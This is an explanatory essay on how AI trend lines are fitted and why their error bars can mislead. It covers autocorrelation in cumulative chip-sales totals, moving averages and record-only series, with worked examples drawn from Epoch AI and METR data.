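# Autocorrelation and cumulative series in AI trend extrapolation

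## How AI trend lines are made and what their error bars assume

To extrapolate a trend, an analyst fits a simple curve, usually a straight line, to past values of a quantity and extends it beyond the last observation to forecast later values. In AI forecasting, the quantity may be the computing power of all AI chips sold, the size of the largest data centre, or a score for how capable the best models are. Much of the data comes from Epoch AI, which tracks computing hardware and test results, and METR, a research non-profit that measures which tasks AI systems can complete on their own.

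Such charts usually show a growth rate and error bars. The standard error bars assume that errors are independent, so that one point landing above the line doesn't make the next point any more or less likely to. Many AI series violate this assumption because their errors are correlated with earlier errors, which statisticians call autocorrelation.

### From a rising curve to a growth rate

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage curves upward on an ordinary chart, and taking logarithms straightens it. In logarithms to base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The analyst then fits the line

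log₂(y) = a + b·t

where y is the quantity, t is the date in years, a is a starting level and b is the slope. In base 2 the slope counts doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b years and the quantity multiplies by 2^b every year. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a line of this kind to METR's measure of AI ability and reported a doubling every 207 days. That is a slope of about 1.76 doublings a year, or growth of 3.4 times a year. Likewise, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is the same thing as doubling every nine months.

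Analysts usually choose a and b by ordinary least squares. A residual is an observed value minus the fitted line's value at the same point, and least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For example, Epoch AI fitted a line to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability estimated from many tests. The line covers record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71 on its release in April 2026, when the line stood at 160.13, so its residual was +1.58.

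R-squared is the share of the series' variation that the line accounts for, calculated as one minus the sum of squared residuals divided by the total sum of squares around the mean. A value of 1 means every point lies on the line. R-squared is a weak guide for a steeply rising series, because nearly all the variation is the rise itself and almost any upward line will account for most of it. It also tends to be higher when the series is short. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found an R-squared of 0.97 between scores on one mathematics test and METR's measure, against 0.85 for their own many-test index. They discounted the higher figure because it was based on about ten models, and high correlations can easily occur with so few.

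The standard error describes how far an estimated slope would typically be from the true one if the errors were drawn again at random. If the errors are independent, it equals s / √Σ(t − t̄)², where s is the typical size of a residual and the sum adds up each date's squared distance from the average date. It shrinks with more data points or a longer span of time. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimated slope, and somewhat more for short series. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

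A prediction interval gives the range in which a future observation is likely to fall. It is wider than an interval for the line itself because it allows for the scatter of single points as well as uncertainty about the line. For the next record-setting model, if it arrives on 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's line gives an ECI of 169.95, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.23 to 176.37. To build this interval, Epoch AI refitted the line in 500 resampled versions of the index and then added the scatter of models around each line. Its interval for the rate of progress uses only the spread of the 500 slopes, so it includes the uncertainty in the scores but not the scatter of models around the line. In the prediction interval, Epoch AI treated that scatter as independent from one model to the next.

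### What happens when errors persist

Thirty thermometer readings from different days estimate a month's average temperature fairly well, but thirty from one afternoon do not, because they all share the error from that day's weather. Averaging doesn't remove this shared error, and the formula for the standard error doesn't account for it. The afternoon readings' effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, is close to one.

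When a trend line's errors are positively autocorrelated, a point above the line tends to have neighbours above it. The errors then cancel slowly, and a run of high points near the end of the series can tilt the whole line. The fitted slope can still be right on average, but the naive standard error, which least squares calculates by treating all errors as independent, is too small. The size of the understatement depends on how strongly and how long the errors persist.

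How long shocks persist matters most for forecasting. A trend-stationary series returns to a fixed line after each shock. A random walk with drift adds an average step plus a random shock every period, and it has no tendency to return to an earlier line. The table shows six invented values of each series, built from the same shocks and underlying growth of 10 per period.

| Period | Shock | Trend-stationary | Random walk with drift |
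|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | +4 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | −1 | 29 | 33 |
| 4 | +3 | 43 | 46 |
| 5 | −2 | 48 | 54 |
| 6 | +1 | 61 | 65 |

In the trend-stationary column the shock of +4 is gone by period 3, where the value is the line's 30 less 1. In the random walk, period 3 starts from 24, adds 10 and loses 1, so the early gain stays in the series for good. (Statisticians say that such a series has a unit root.)

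Least squares gives the trend-stationary numbers a slope of 9.74, with a standard error of 0.61 and an R-squared of 0.985. It gives the random walk a slope of 10.80, with a standard error of 0.38 and an R-squared of 0.995. The true growth is 10 in both, so the less accurate slope has the better fit and the narrower error bars. An analyst who knew that the second column was a random walk would instead average its five steps (14, 9, 13, 8 and 11) and get 11 with a standard error of 1.14, three times as large. We can't tell from six made-up numbers how often this happens, but the mechanism is general. Accumulated shocks drift smoothly, and the fitted line tilts to follow them, which leaves residuals that look small.

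The forecasts also differ. The trend-stationary series should be near 70 in period 7, and the uncertainty from shocks is no larger ten periods later. The random walk should be near 75 in period 7, but its uncertainty grows because each further period adds another shock. With shocks of the size in the table, its typical forecast error is 2.5 after one period and about 8 after ten.

It is unclear whether AI progress returns to its trend line after a jump. If a model leads only because its developer released it a few months early, it may not change the trend, and its successors will fall back towards the line. But a new training method that every laboratory copies improves all later models, so there is no reason to expect a return to the old line.

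### What the points on AI charts are

**Cumulative totals.** A cumulative series is a running total, such as all AI chips sold to date. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts chips of different makes into equivalents of one Nvidia processor, the H100. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. Because each total includes all earlier sales, overestimating one quarter by 100,000 chips makes every later total 100,000 too high. Errors persist in the same way in the random-walk column above. The database also does not subtract retired chips, so the total cannot fall. The amount added each quarter varies much more. Epoch AI found that its growth slowed from roughly 6 times a year in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

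Chip companies seldom publish sales by calendar quarter. When Epoch AI has only a figure for a longer period, it assumes a constant rate of sales within it. You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimate in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that Amazon deployed about 850,000 of its Trainium2 chips in the first half of 2025 and 1.15 million in the second. Spreading these evenly gives quarterly figures of 425,000, 425,000, 575,000 and 575,000, so four points on a chart come from two estimates. Carrying an old value forward has a similar effect. Their figure of 1.3 million chips at two Amazon sites in January 2026 includes an estimate for one site from June 2025.

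**Record series.** Many charts keep only the models that beat every earlier model, often called the frontier or the state of the art. The ECI trend lines use 13 record-setters among reasoning models and 10 among earlier models, out of well over a hundred releases in Epoch AI's table. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59 in July 2026 but is not on the line because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.48 in June. A record series can only rise. Overestimating one model's score also raises the score that later models must beat, which can exclude some of them from the series. Data centres have a record series too, and Epoch AI found that the largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

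The points on capability charts are estimates from a statistical model and have errors of their own, because nobody can measure an AI model's capability directly.

METR's time horizon is the best-known example. METR recorded how long skilled people took to complete a set of mostly software tasks. It then ran each AI model on the same tasks and fitted a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* against reading it as the time an AI can work alone. It also doesn't mean that a model has even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon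 is about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third and always failed at another third. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The ECI merges results from 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI calls its standard tests. Its central equation, as Epoch AI sets it out, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 takes the expected score from 25% to 72%. On a flatter benchmark of similar difficulty, the same rise takes it only from 39% to 59%. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the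 index's launch, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The ECI therefore already behaves like a logarithm, and analysts fit straight lines to it directly.

One calculation produces all the ECI scores, so new results can shift the scores of old models whose own data have not changed. Time horizons also share errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a batch of unusually easy tasks raises the estimate for every model. An error shared equally by all models moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so they trust the slope more than any single horizon. Writing for METR, one of the paper's main authors gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

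Errors are harder to deal with when models released close together share them but models released far apart do not. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that, for AI models, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's estimated time horizon across that whole range, so the estimates for models released around the time this happened may all be too high or all be too low. They also note that the standard fitting method corresponds to treating every test run as independent given the task's human time. They call this assumption "certainly wrong", though the fitted success curves may still be right.

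### What a chart can support

The easiest claim to defend is that progress is happening. The estimated time horizon grew by a factor of 3,300 between GPT-2 and o3, and errors by a factor of two or even ten in individual estimates cannot produce a rise that large, whether or not the errors are correlated.

The speed of progress is harder to estimate, because the margin of error around the slope depends on assumptions about the errors. Some of those assumptions matter little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But that check covers how METR measures each point. Persistent shocks to progress itself are a separate source of uncertainty, which more accurate timing of the human workers would not reduce.

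A standard error does not show whether a trend will continue. Even a slope estimated perfectly from past data predicts the future only if the process behind it stays the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this as the method's main limitation, since extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Ho and colleagues tested this on their own data by cutting the series off at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared, and extending the line. Over the following year, the line ran slightly below the new models.

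## The mathematics of cumulative totals and moving averages

When the points on a chart are averages or running totals, each point's error is a weighted sum of several earlier errors. The weights determine how much the scatter shrinks and how far the naive standard error falls below the true one.

### How averaging hides errors

Suppose chip sales run exactly on trend except for one quarter, which is 4 units too high. In a four-quarter moving average, that single error becomes four errors of +1. They still add up to 4, but the sum of their squares falls from 16 to 4. Least squares measures scatter by squared errors, so the averaged series looks twice as precise. Yet the fitted line tilts almost as much as before, because four neighbouring errors of +1 change its slope about as much as one error of +4.

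The general case works the same way. Let u(t) be the original errors, independent of each other and each with variance σ². The error in the plotted series is

e(t) = w₀·u(t) + w₁·u(t − 1) + w₂·u(t − 2) + …

where the weights w add up to 1. Because the original errors are independent, the variance of e(t) is σ²·Σw², the original variance times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is below 1 whenever several periods share the weight. The long-run variance adds in the covariances between each error and all its neighbours, and it equals σ²·(Σw)². Since the weights add up to 1, this is just σ², the same as before the averaging.

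The slope's accuracy depends on the long-run variance. The least-squares slope differs from the true slope by Σ(t − t̄)·e(t) / Σ(t − t̄)². Each original error u(t) enters the numerator several times, with weights that add up to 1 and nearly the same value of t − t̄ each time. The numerator is therefore roughly Σ(t − t̄)·u(t), the same as in a regression on the unaveraged data, so both slopes have a true standard error of about σ / √Σ(t − t̄)². The naive formula uses the smaller residual scatter, σ·√Σw², instead of σ, so it understates the standard error by a factor of 1/√Σw².

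In a k-period moving average, every weight is 1/k, so the squared weights add up to 1/k and averaging divides the naive standard error by √k. A four-quarter average halves it, and a twelve-month average divides it by about 3.5.

### From additions to a running total

A running total doesn't look like an average, but its logarithm behaves like one when additions grow exponentially. If additions grow by a factor G each period, the previous period's additions were 1/G as large as the latest, those before them 1/G² as large, and so on. The share of the total that comes from j periods ago is

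w(j) = (1 − 1/G) / G^j

and these shares add up to 1. If the latest additions make up a quarter of the total and are 10% too high, the total is 2.5% too high. The error in the log of the total is thus a weighted average of the proportional errors in the additions, with the newest weighted most. An equivalent formula is

e(t) = r·e(t − 1) + (1 − r)·u(t), where r = 1/G

In a first-order autoregression, each error is a fixed fraction r of the previous error plus a new independent term, and r is also the correlation between neighbouring errors. If the new term has weight 1 − r, as in an exponential moving average, the squared weights on the current and past terms add up to (1 − r)/(1 + r).

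If quarterly data grow 3.3 times a year, G is the fourth root of 3.3, or about 1.35, which makes the correlation about 0.74. The squared weights add up to 0.148, so the residual scatter of the total is about 38% of the scatter in the additions, and the naive standard error is about 2.6 times too small. If the additions scatter by about 30% around their line for 16 quarters, their R-squared is around 0.95 and the total's is about 0.99, even though the total contains no new observations.

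An overcount stays in the total permanently, but its share shrinks as the total grows. The error it causes in the total's logarithm halves every time the total doubles, which takes seven months if the total grows 3.3-fold a year. Faster growth therefore makes the problem milder, as the table shows for quarterly data.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Correlation of neighbouring errors | Scatter relative to additions | Naive standard error too small by |
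|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.90 | 23% | 4.4× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.80 | 34% | 3.0× |
| 3.3× | 7.0 months | 0.74 | 38% | 2.6× |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 0.64 | 47% | 2.1× |

The correlation and the factor also depend on the period. With growth of 3.3 times a year, monthly totals have a correlation of 0.91 and a factor of 4.5, while yearly totals have a correlation of 0.30 and a factor of 1.4. An analyst who switches from yearly to monthly totals gets twelve times as many points and much narrower naive error bars, but most of the narrowing is spurious. The same arithmetic applies to any exponentially growing count, including the cumulative case counts of an epidemic.

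These results assume that the errors in the additions are independent and small, and that the series is long compared with its doubling time. The errors must be small because converting percentages to logarithms is only approximate, and the approximation breaks down when additions swing by a factor of two. At 3.3-fold growth the series does not have to be very long, since an exact calculation for 16 quarters gives a factor of about 2.5 instead of 2.6. A short stretch of a long-running total also holds a little real extra information, because its first point summarises all the earlier additions.

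The count must also have started long before the first plotted point, because a total that starts from zero grows faster than the additions at first. If the additions grow by a factor of 1.35 a quarter, the second quarter's total is 2.35 times the first. A line fitted to the first 16 quarters of such a total gives growth of 4.2 times a year, even though the additions grow by 3.3 times a year and the data contain no noise.

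### When growth is slow

As G approaches 1, so does r, and errors take longer to fade. If additions don't grow, the total is a random walk with drift. In a few years of data, a slowly growing total can be hard to distinguish from a random walk.

The factor 1/√Σw² no longer applies at that point, because errors do not fade within the series. For a straight line fitted to a random walk of n points, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of roughly √(1.5n), which is about 5 for 16 points and 12 for 100. The naive formula would stay accurate as data were added if the errors were independent, but for a random walk its relative error grows with every added point, even though the slope estimate slowly improves.

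### Counting independent observations

The effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of observations. For a first-order autoregression it is approximately

n·(1 − r)/(1 + r)

Sixteen quarterly totals with a correlation of 0.74 are equivalent to 2.4 independent values. For a k-period moving average, n values are equivalent to n/k independent ones, so 16 quarterly values of a four-quarter average are equivalent to four, one for each year.

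Four years of sales data can still be useful with an effective sample size of 2.4. The 16 additions are independent but noisy, and they carry about as much information on the slope as 2.4 values with the much smaller scatter of the totals. The naive calculation is wrong because it combines a sample size of 16 with that smaller scatter.

The formula was derived for the accuracy of an average, and it applies to slopes only when the series is long. At growth of 1.5 times a year, it gives 16 quarterly totals an effective sample size of 0.8. A value below one is a sign that the approximation has failed and that random-walk arithmetic would work better.

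### Cycles and correlations that averaging creates

Averaging also makes errors stay on one side of the trend line for longer. Independent errors have an even chance of switching sides each quarter, so they stay on one side for two quarters on average. With a correlation of 0.74 and normally distributed errors, the average stay is 4.3 quarters. A chart of the total tends to show a year or so above the line followed by a year or so below it, which is easy to mistake for a boom and a slump. Statisticians call this the Slutsky–Yule effect, after Eugen Slutsky and George Udny Yule, who in the 1920s studied how sums and averages of random numbers can produce convincing waves. On a chart of AI progress, such a wave could be mistaken for an acceleration. The waves are irregular and have no fixed period, so they don't help predict the next turn.

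Smoothing can also make an unrelated forecast look good. In *The Second Biggest Error In Time Series*, Briggs compares a forecast with data it barely matches, with an R-squared of 0.03. The more he smooths the data, the higher the R-squared climbs, although the forecast is no better. When he smooths pairs of unrelated simulated series, correlations near zero also become large. This effect is common but not certain, since he notes that smoothing can lower a correlation in some cases.

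Adam (1972) showed in *A Further Note on Correlation Coefficients Derived from Cumulative Distributions* that the correlation between two cumulative series can take any value, depending on the averages of the two series before they are summed. The running total of any series of positive numbers rises, and two rising totals correlate strongly whatever their cause. A near-perfect correlation between total installed computing power and another rising measure of AI is therefore weak evidence of a link between them.

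Taking differences undoes a running total exactly, because subtracting each total from the next recovers the additions. It doesn't undo averaging so cleanly. Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, considered a random walk whose steps are independent. If an analyst averages it over successive blocks of m periods and takes the differences between neighbouring blocks, those differences have a correlation of

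(m² − 1) / (2·(2m² + 1))

The correlation between successive differences of block averages is 0.21 for blocks of three periods, such as months within a quarter, and approaches 0.25 for long blocks. It arises because a step in the middle of one block raises only part of that block's average, and the rest of its effect shows up in the next difference. A teaching page from San José State University works through a similar case with overlapping two-period averages and recommends using values at fixed moments, such as the end of each interval. With a correlation of 0.25, the naive standard error of average growth is too small by a factor of about 1.2. This problem is much milder than the one in a running total, but it can make growth look as if it had momentum.

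### How Epoch AI measures installed computing power

Epoch AI has published trends for installed computing power that use both approaches. For the broader trend, which covers chips from all the major designers, it reports that total available capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The regression uses the logarithm of the quantities sold each quarter rather than the total, and the interval comes from the ordinary standard error of the slope. Using quarterly quantities to estimate growth in the total is reasonable as long as growth is steady, because both then grow at the same rate. It also avoids the extra autocorrelation that a running total would create.

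An earlier trend covers Nvidia alone. Epoch AI started from a dataset of known computing clusters, which accounted for only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and scaled it up each quarter to match the company's reported revenue. It then subtracted chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of five years, and fitted an exponential curve to the remaining total. The fit gave growth of 2.3 times a year since 2019, with a 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is less than a third as wide as the one for quarterly sales.

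The two intervals measure different kinds of uncertainty. Epoch AI bootstrapped the Nvidia total by resampling the list of clusters 500 times, rebuilding the total and refitting the curve each time. This shows how much the result depends on which clusters were in the dataset. But Nvidia's revenue history is the same in all 500 versions, so the interval leaves out the possibility that a few strong or weak years of sales skewed the estimated growth rate. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis with yearly instead of quarterly data, it got growth of 2.1 times a year, which is a modest change but falls outside the reported interval.

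The quarterly sales figures are not fully independent either. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing revenue by estimated prices, and it assumes one price range for a whole year, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024. If the true average was near the bottom of that range, the estimates for all four quarters of 2024 are too low. There is some evidence of errors like this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million.

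Nvidia's accounting calendar adds more correlation. Its fiscal quarters end about a month after the calendar quarters, and Epoch AI interpolates to line them up. If sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter, a calendar quarter consists of one-third of one fiscal quarter and two-thirds of the next. The correlation this step alone creates between neighbouring quarters is the product of the two weights (2/9) divided by the sum of their squares (5/9), or 0.4, which makes the naive standard error too small by a factor of 1.3.

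### Fitting sales and totals from the same data

Epoch AI's table gives sales by chip and quarter, which allows a direct comparison. The figures below are for Nvidia chips, in H100-equivalents, over the 14 quarters from Q2 2022 to Q3 2025. Each row is an ordinary least-squares fit to logarithms, with the naive 90% interval.

| What the line fits | Growth per year | Naive 90% interval | R-squared |
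|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly sales | 3.3× | 3.0 to 3.7 | 0.97 |
| Total counted from 2022 | 4.0× | 3.8 to 4.3 | 0.99 |
| Total including earlier chips | 2.8× | 2.7 to 2.9 | 0.99 |

The last row adds roughly 330,000 H100-equivalents that were already in place at the end of 2021, according to Epoch AI's earlier Nvidia series. Both totals fit a straight line better than sales do and have narrower intervals, but the two intervals are far from overlapping, even though the totals differ only in whether they include chips from before 2022. The 2.8 fairly describes how fast the stock grew over those years. Neither total gives a reliable growth rate for sales, and the naive error bars don't reflect this problem.

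The interval for quarterly sales is also too narrow, because the residuals have a correlation of 0.46 from one quarter to the next. Sales were below the fitted line in late 2022 and early 2023 and above it for the following year. Interpolation alone would produce a similar correlation, but 14 quarters are too few to rule out real runs of strong and weak demand.

A change in growth also shows up sooner in sales than in the cumulative total. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. These figures imply that the stock grew about 3.9 times in 2024. If new installations kept growing 2.7 times a year, the stock would grow 2.8 times in 2026 and then settle towards 2.7 times a year. The stock's growth would therefore slow every year from 2025 to 2027, even if the growth of new installations did not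 change after 2025.

Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth in additions since 2024 is just below the interval of 2.7 to 4.1 that it had reported for the period since 2022. A single trend line fitted to both the surge of 2023 and the slower years after it estimates the average growth rate, and its standard error doesn't account for a change in that rate. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Such slowdowns are harder to confirm in a noisier series, which is appropriate when the evidence is weak.

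Regressing additions also has drawbacks. In Epoch AI's table, data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. In the first quarter of that year, they make up a quarter of the computing power sold but less than a tenth of the running total, so their arrival distorts the sales series more. Incomplete quarters also distort sales more than the running total. Sales from all the companies grew by a factor of about 3.9 a year over the 14 complete quarters, but including the partly reported last quarter of 2025 lowers this to 3.4, near the published figure.

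Additions are the safer check because a gap or jump in coverage shows up as a large residual, whereas the cumulative total smooths it over. If regressions on the additions and the total give similar growth rates, the wider interval from the additions is the better one to report because it reflects the uncertainty more accurately. If they disagree, either growth has not been steady or the starting stock is wrong, and no single growth rate describes the series well. Errors in the additions can still carry over from one period to the next, in which case their error bars need a further correction, such as autocorrelation-robust standard errors.

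### Training compute is a different kind of series

Epoch AI's best-known growth rate is for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a single model. GPT-4's training compute doesn't include GPT-3's, so an error in one estimate doesn't automatically carry over to the next, and the formulas for running totals don't apply.

In May 2024 Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Models counted as notable if, for example, they were highly cited, widely used or the best on a recognised test. For models that were among the ten largest when released, the factor was 5.3, with an interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Epoch AI computed the intervals by resampling the models 1,000 times and refitting the trend line each time.

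An ordinary bootstrap treats the models as independent draws. But models from the same period share generations of chips, and models from the same company share budgets and methods, so their errors may be correlated for reasons unrelated to running totals. The top-ten series has less scatter partly because it leaves out smaller models, and whether a model qualifies depends on those released before it.

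The intervals also depend on the assumption of one constant growth rate, which made more difference for the largest models than sampling error. Epoch AI found that a line with a slowdown around 2018 fitted better in all 1,000 of its resamples. After the slowdown, growth was 4.2 times a year (interval 3.6 to 4.9). That estimate leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems with exceptionally large training compute. Including both lowers the later rate to 3.3 (2.8 to 4.1). If Epoch AI had used only models from before GPT-3's release in 2020, it would have reported 6.9 times a year for the largest models (5.9 to 8.0).

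Growth estimates based only on recent data are much less certain. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8, which is consistent with either no change in the trend or a large one. Epoch AI summarized its results as growth of 4 to 5 times a year, relying more on the rough agreement between several ways of selecting models than on any single interval. It later estimated growth for the largest language models at about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

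## The mathematics of keeping only record-setting models

Averaging smooths a series by blending neighbouring errors. A record series becomes smooth because it leaves points out, including most of the disappointing results.

### How selection improves the fit

Suppose ten models come out at equal intervals and true capability rises by 3 points each time. Each model's score is its true capability plus a random error.

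| Release | True capability | Error | Score | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | +1 | 104 | Yes |
| 2 | 106 | +5 | 111 | Yes |
| 3 | 109 | −6 | 103 | No |
| 4 | 112 | −2 | 110 | No |
| 5 | 115 | +4 | 119 | Yes |
| 6 | 118 | −7 | 111 | No |
| 7 | 121 | −3 | 118 | No |
| 8 | 124 | +6 | 130 | Yes |
| 9 | 127 | −4 | 123 | No |
| 10 | 130 | +6 | 136 | Yes |

Least squares gives these results:

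| | All ten models | Five records |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per release | 3.17 | 3.42 |
| R-squared | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Typical residual | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Naive standard error of the slope | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The record series has half as many points as the full series, yet its naive standard error is only about a third as large. Its slope is also further from the true value of 3. All five records have positive errors and all five omitted models have negative ones, so omitting those models removed most of the scatter. The line through the records ends about 6 points above true capability.

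Release 2 scored 111 partly by luck, so release 4, a better model that scored 110, did not set a record. The errors of successive records are therefore not independent draws, although the naive formula assumes they are.

The same thing happens when there is no progress. If the ten models were equally good, their scores would differ only by the errors in the table. The records would then be +1, +5 and +6 (the last +6 only ties the record), and a line through them would rise by 0.52 per release. Any record series with at least two points slopes upward, so the slope alone is not evidence of progress. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the monotonic rise in frontier performance on every major benchmark from 2020 to 2025 as a clear pattern, but it defines the frontier as the running maximum, which cannot fall.

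### Lucky scores

The top score in a noisy contest tends to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for its size. If N equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the winner's score is too high by an average of

σ·m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With errors of 2 points and ten models, the winner's score is about 3.1 points too high. The excess is smaller when the models really differ. If real differences account for a share λ of the variance in scores, the formula becomes σ·√(1 − λ)·m(N), which gives 2.2 points when λ is one half.

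Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this excess for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, measured how much higher the top model in each sample scored there than on all 500 tasks, and rescaled the difference to the full benchmark. They estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Those seven new leaders may still have been better than the models they beat, whose scores were probably inflated too, but the margins alone are weak evidence of that.

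To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked the top-scoring model on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the two scores differed by 2.4 points on average, and the correction cut this to 0.7. Small benchmarks had the largest corrections, up to 3.9 points on one with 50 tasks. These estimates cover only luck in which tasks a benchmark contains, not the additional variation from running the same model again.

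According to *Position* (2026), researchers who claim a state-of-the-art result usually check only that the new model has a higher average score, not whether the gap is larger than noise or the ranking is stable.

Some ECI records were also set by narrow margins. In Epoch AI's December 2025 dataset, four of the 16 improvements on the previous record were smaller than 1 point. GPT-5 Pro set a record with a score 0.33 points above GPT-5's, while the interval around its score ran from 148.0 to 152.5.

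This excess changes the slope of a trend line only if it grows or shrinks over time. It grows as more models compete and shrinks as measurement becomes more precise, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. In the same dataset, the interval around GPT-4's score is 18 points wide and the one around Gemini 3 Pro's is 7, so the earlier record may well be more inflated.

Time horizons have a related problem that does affect the slope. METR (2026) says it has probably overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This likely inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models, which are also the most recent. METR also skips some releases and warns readers not to assume that its list includes all of the most capable models. If a leading model is missing, a weaker one can enter the series as a record.

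### How many records to expect without progress

Counting records gives a simple test of whether anything has changed. Suppose scores are exchangeable, which means that every order of release is equally likely. The highest of the first k scores is then equally likely to be in any of the k positions, so the kth model sets a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records among n models is

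1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

and the variance is the sum of 1/k − 1/k² over the same terms. As Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, explain, these results hold for any continuous distribution of scores. Ten models should produce 2.9 records on average, and the ten trendless errors above produced three.

If models are released in random order of score, the expected number of records among n models grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of n. For 149 models it is 5.6, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Epoch AI's dataset has 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and 17 of them set records. Randomly shuffling the release order would produce that many less than once in 10,000 tries. Twelve of the 17 records came from roughly the last 100 models, where a random order would produce about one on average.

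A random walk produces many more records than independent scores do, even when it has no drift. After reaching a new high it stays nearby, so the next high is often only a step away. Majumdar and Ziff (2008), in *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, showed that the expected number after N steps, counting the starting point, is

(2N + 1)·C(2N, N) / 4^N

where C(2N, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from 2N. The formula holds for any continuous and symmetric distribution of steps. For 149 points, and so 148 steps, it gives 13.8 records with a standard deviation of 9.7. About a third of such walks have 17 or more. The count therefore rules out "no change" but not a driftless random walk, in which scores wandered upward by chance and had no tendency to keep rising.

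A steady trend would explain the count equally well. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, studied series that rise by a constant amount c per observation and have independent errors. For errors with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve common in the study of extremes, the chance that the nth observation sets a record is exactly

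(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

with c measured in units of the distribution's scale. Instead of falling towards zero as 1/n does, this chance levels off at 1 − e^(−c). Setting c to 0.1, a rise per model of about 0.08 standard deviations of the errors, gives 16.9 records among 149 models.

A trend-stationary process and a unit-root process thus both fit the same count, though their forecasts would have very different prediction intervals. A random walk with upward drift would also fit, since drift adds records. *Record statistics and persistence for a random walk with a drift* (2012) works out the long-run behaviour of such walks, but it found daily stock prices of little use for comparison because the available data hardly reach the long run, and a list of 149 AI models is much shorter than most stock-price histories.

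The data also fit the theory imperfectly because they mix large and small models. On 7 August 2025 alone, OpenAI released GPT-5 at 150.0, GPT-5 mini at 144.2 and GPT-5 nano at 139.8. Under the "no change" hypothesis, this mix does not matter if it stays the same over time, but if large models became more common, some records would come from the changing mix. Mixing model sizes also makes a random walk a poor literal description of the scores, because they drop sharply whenever a small model follows a large one.

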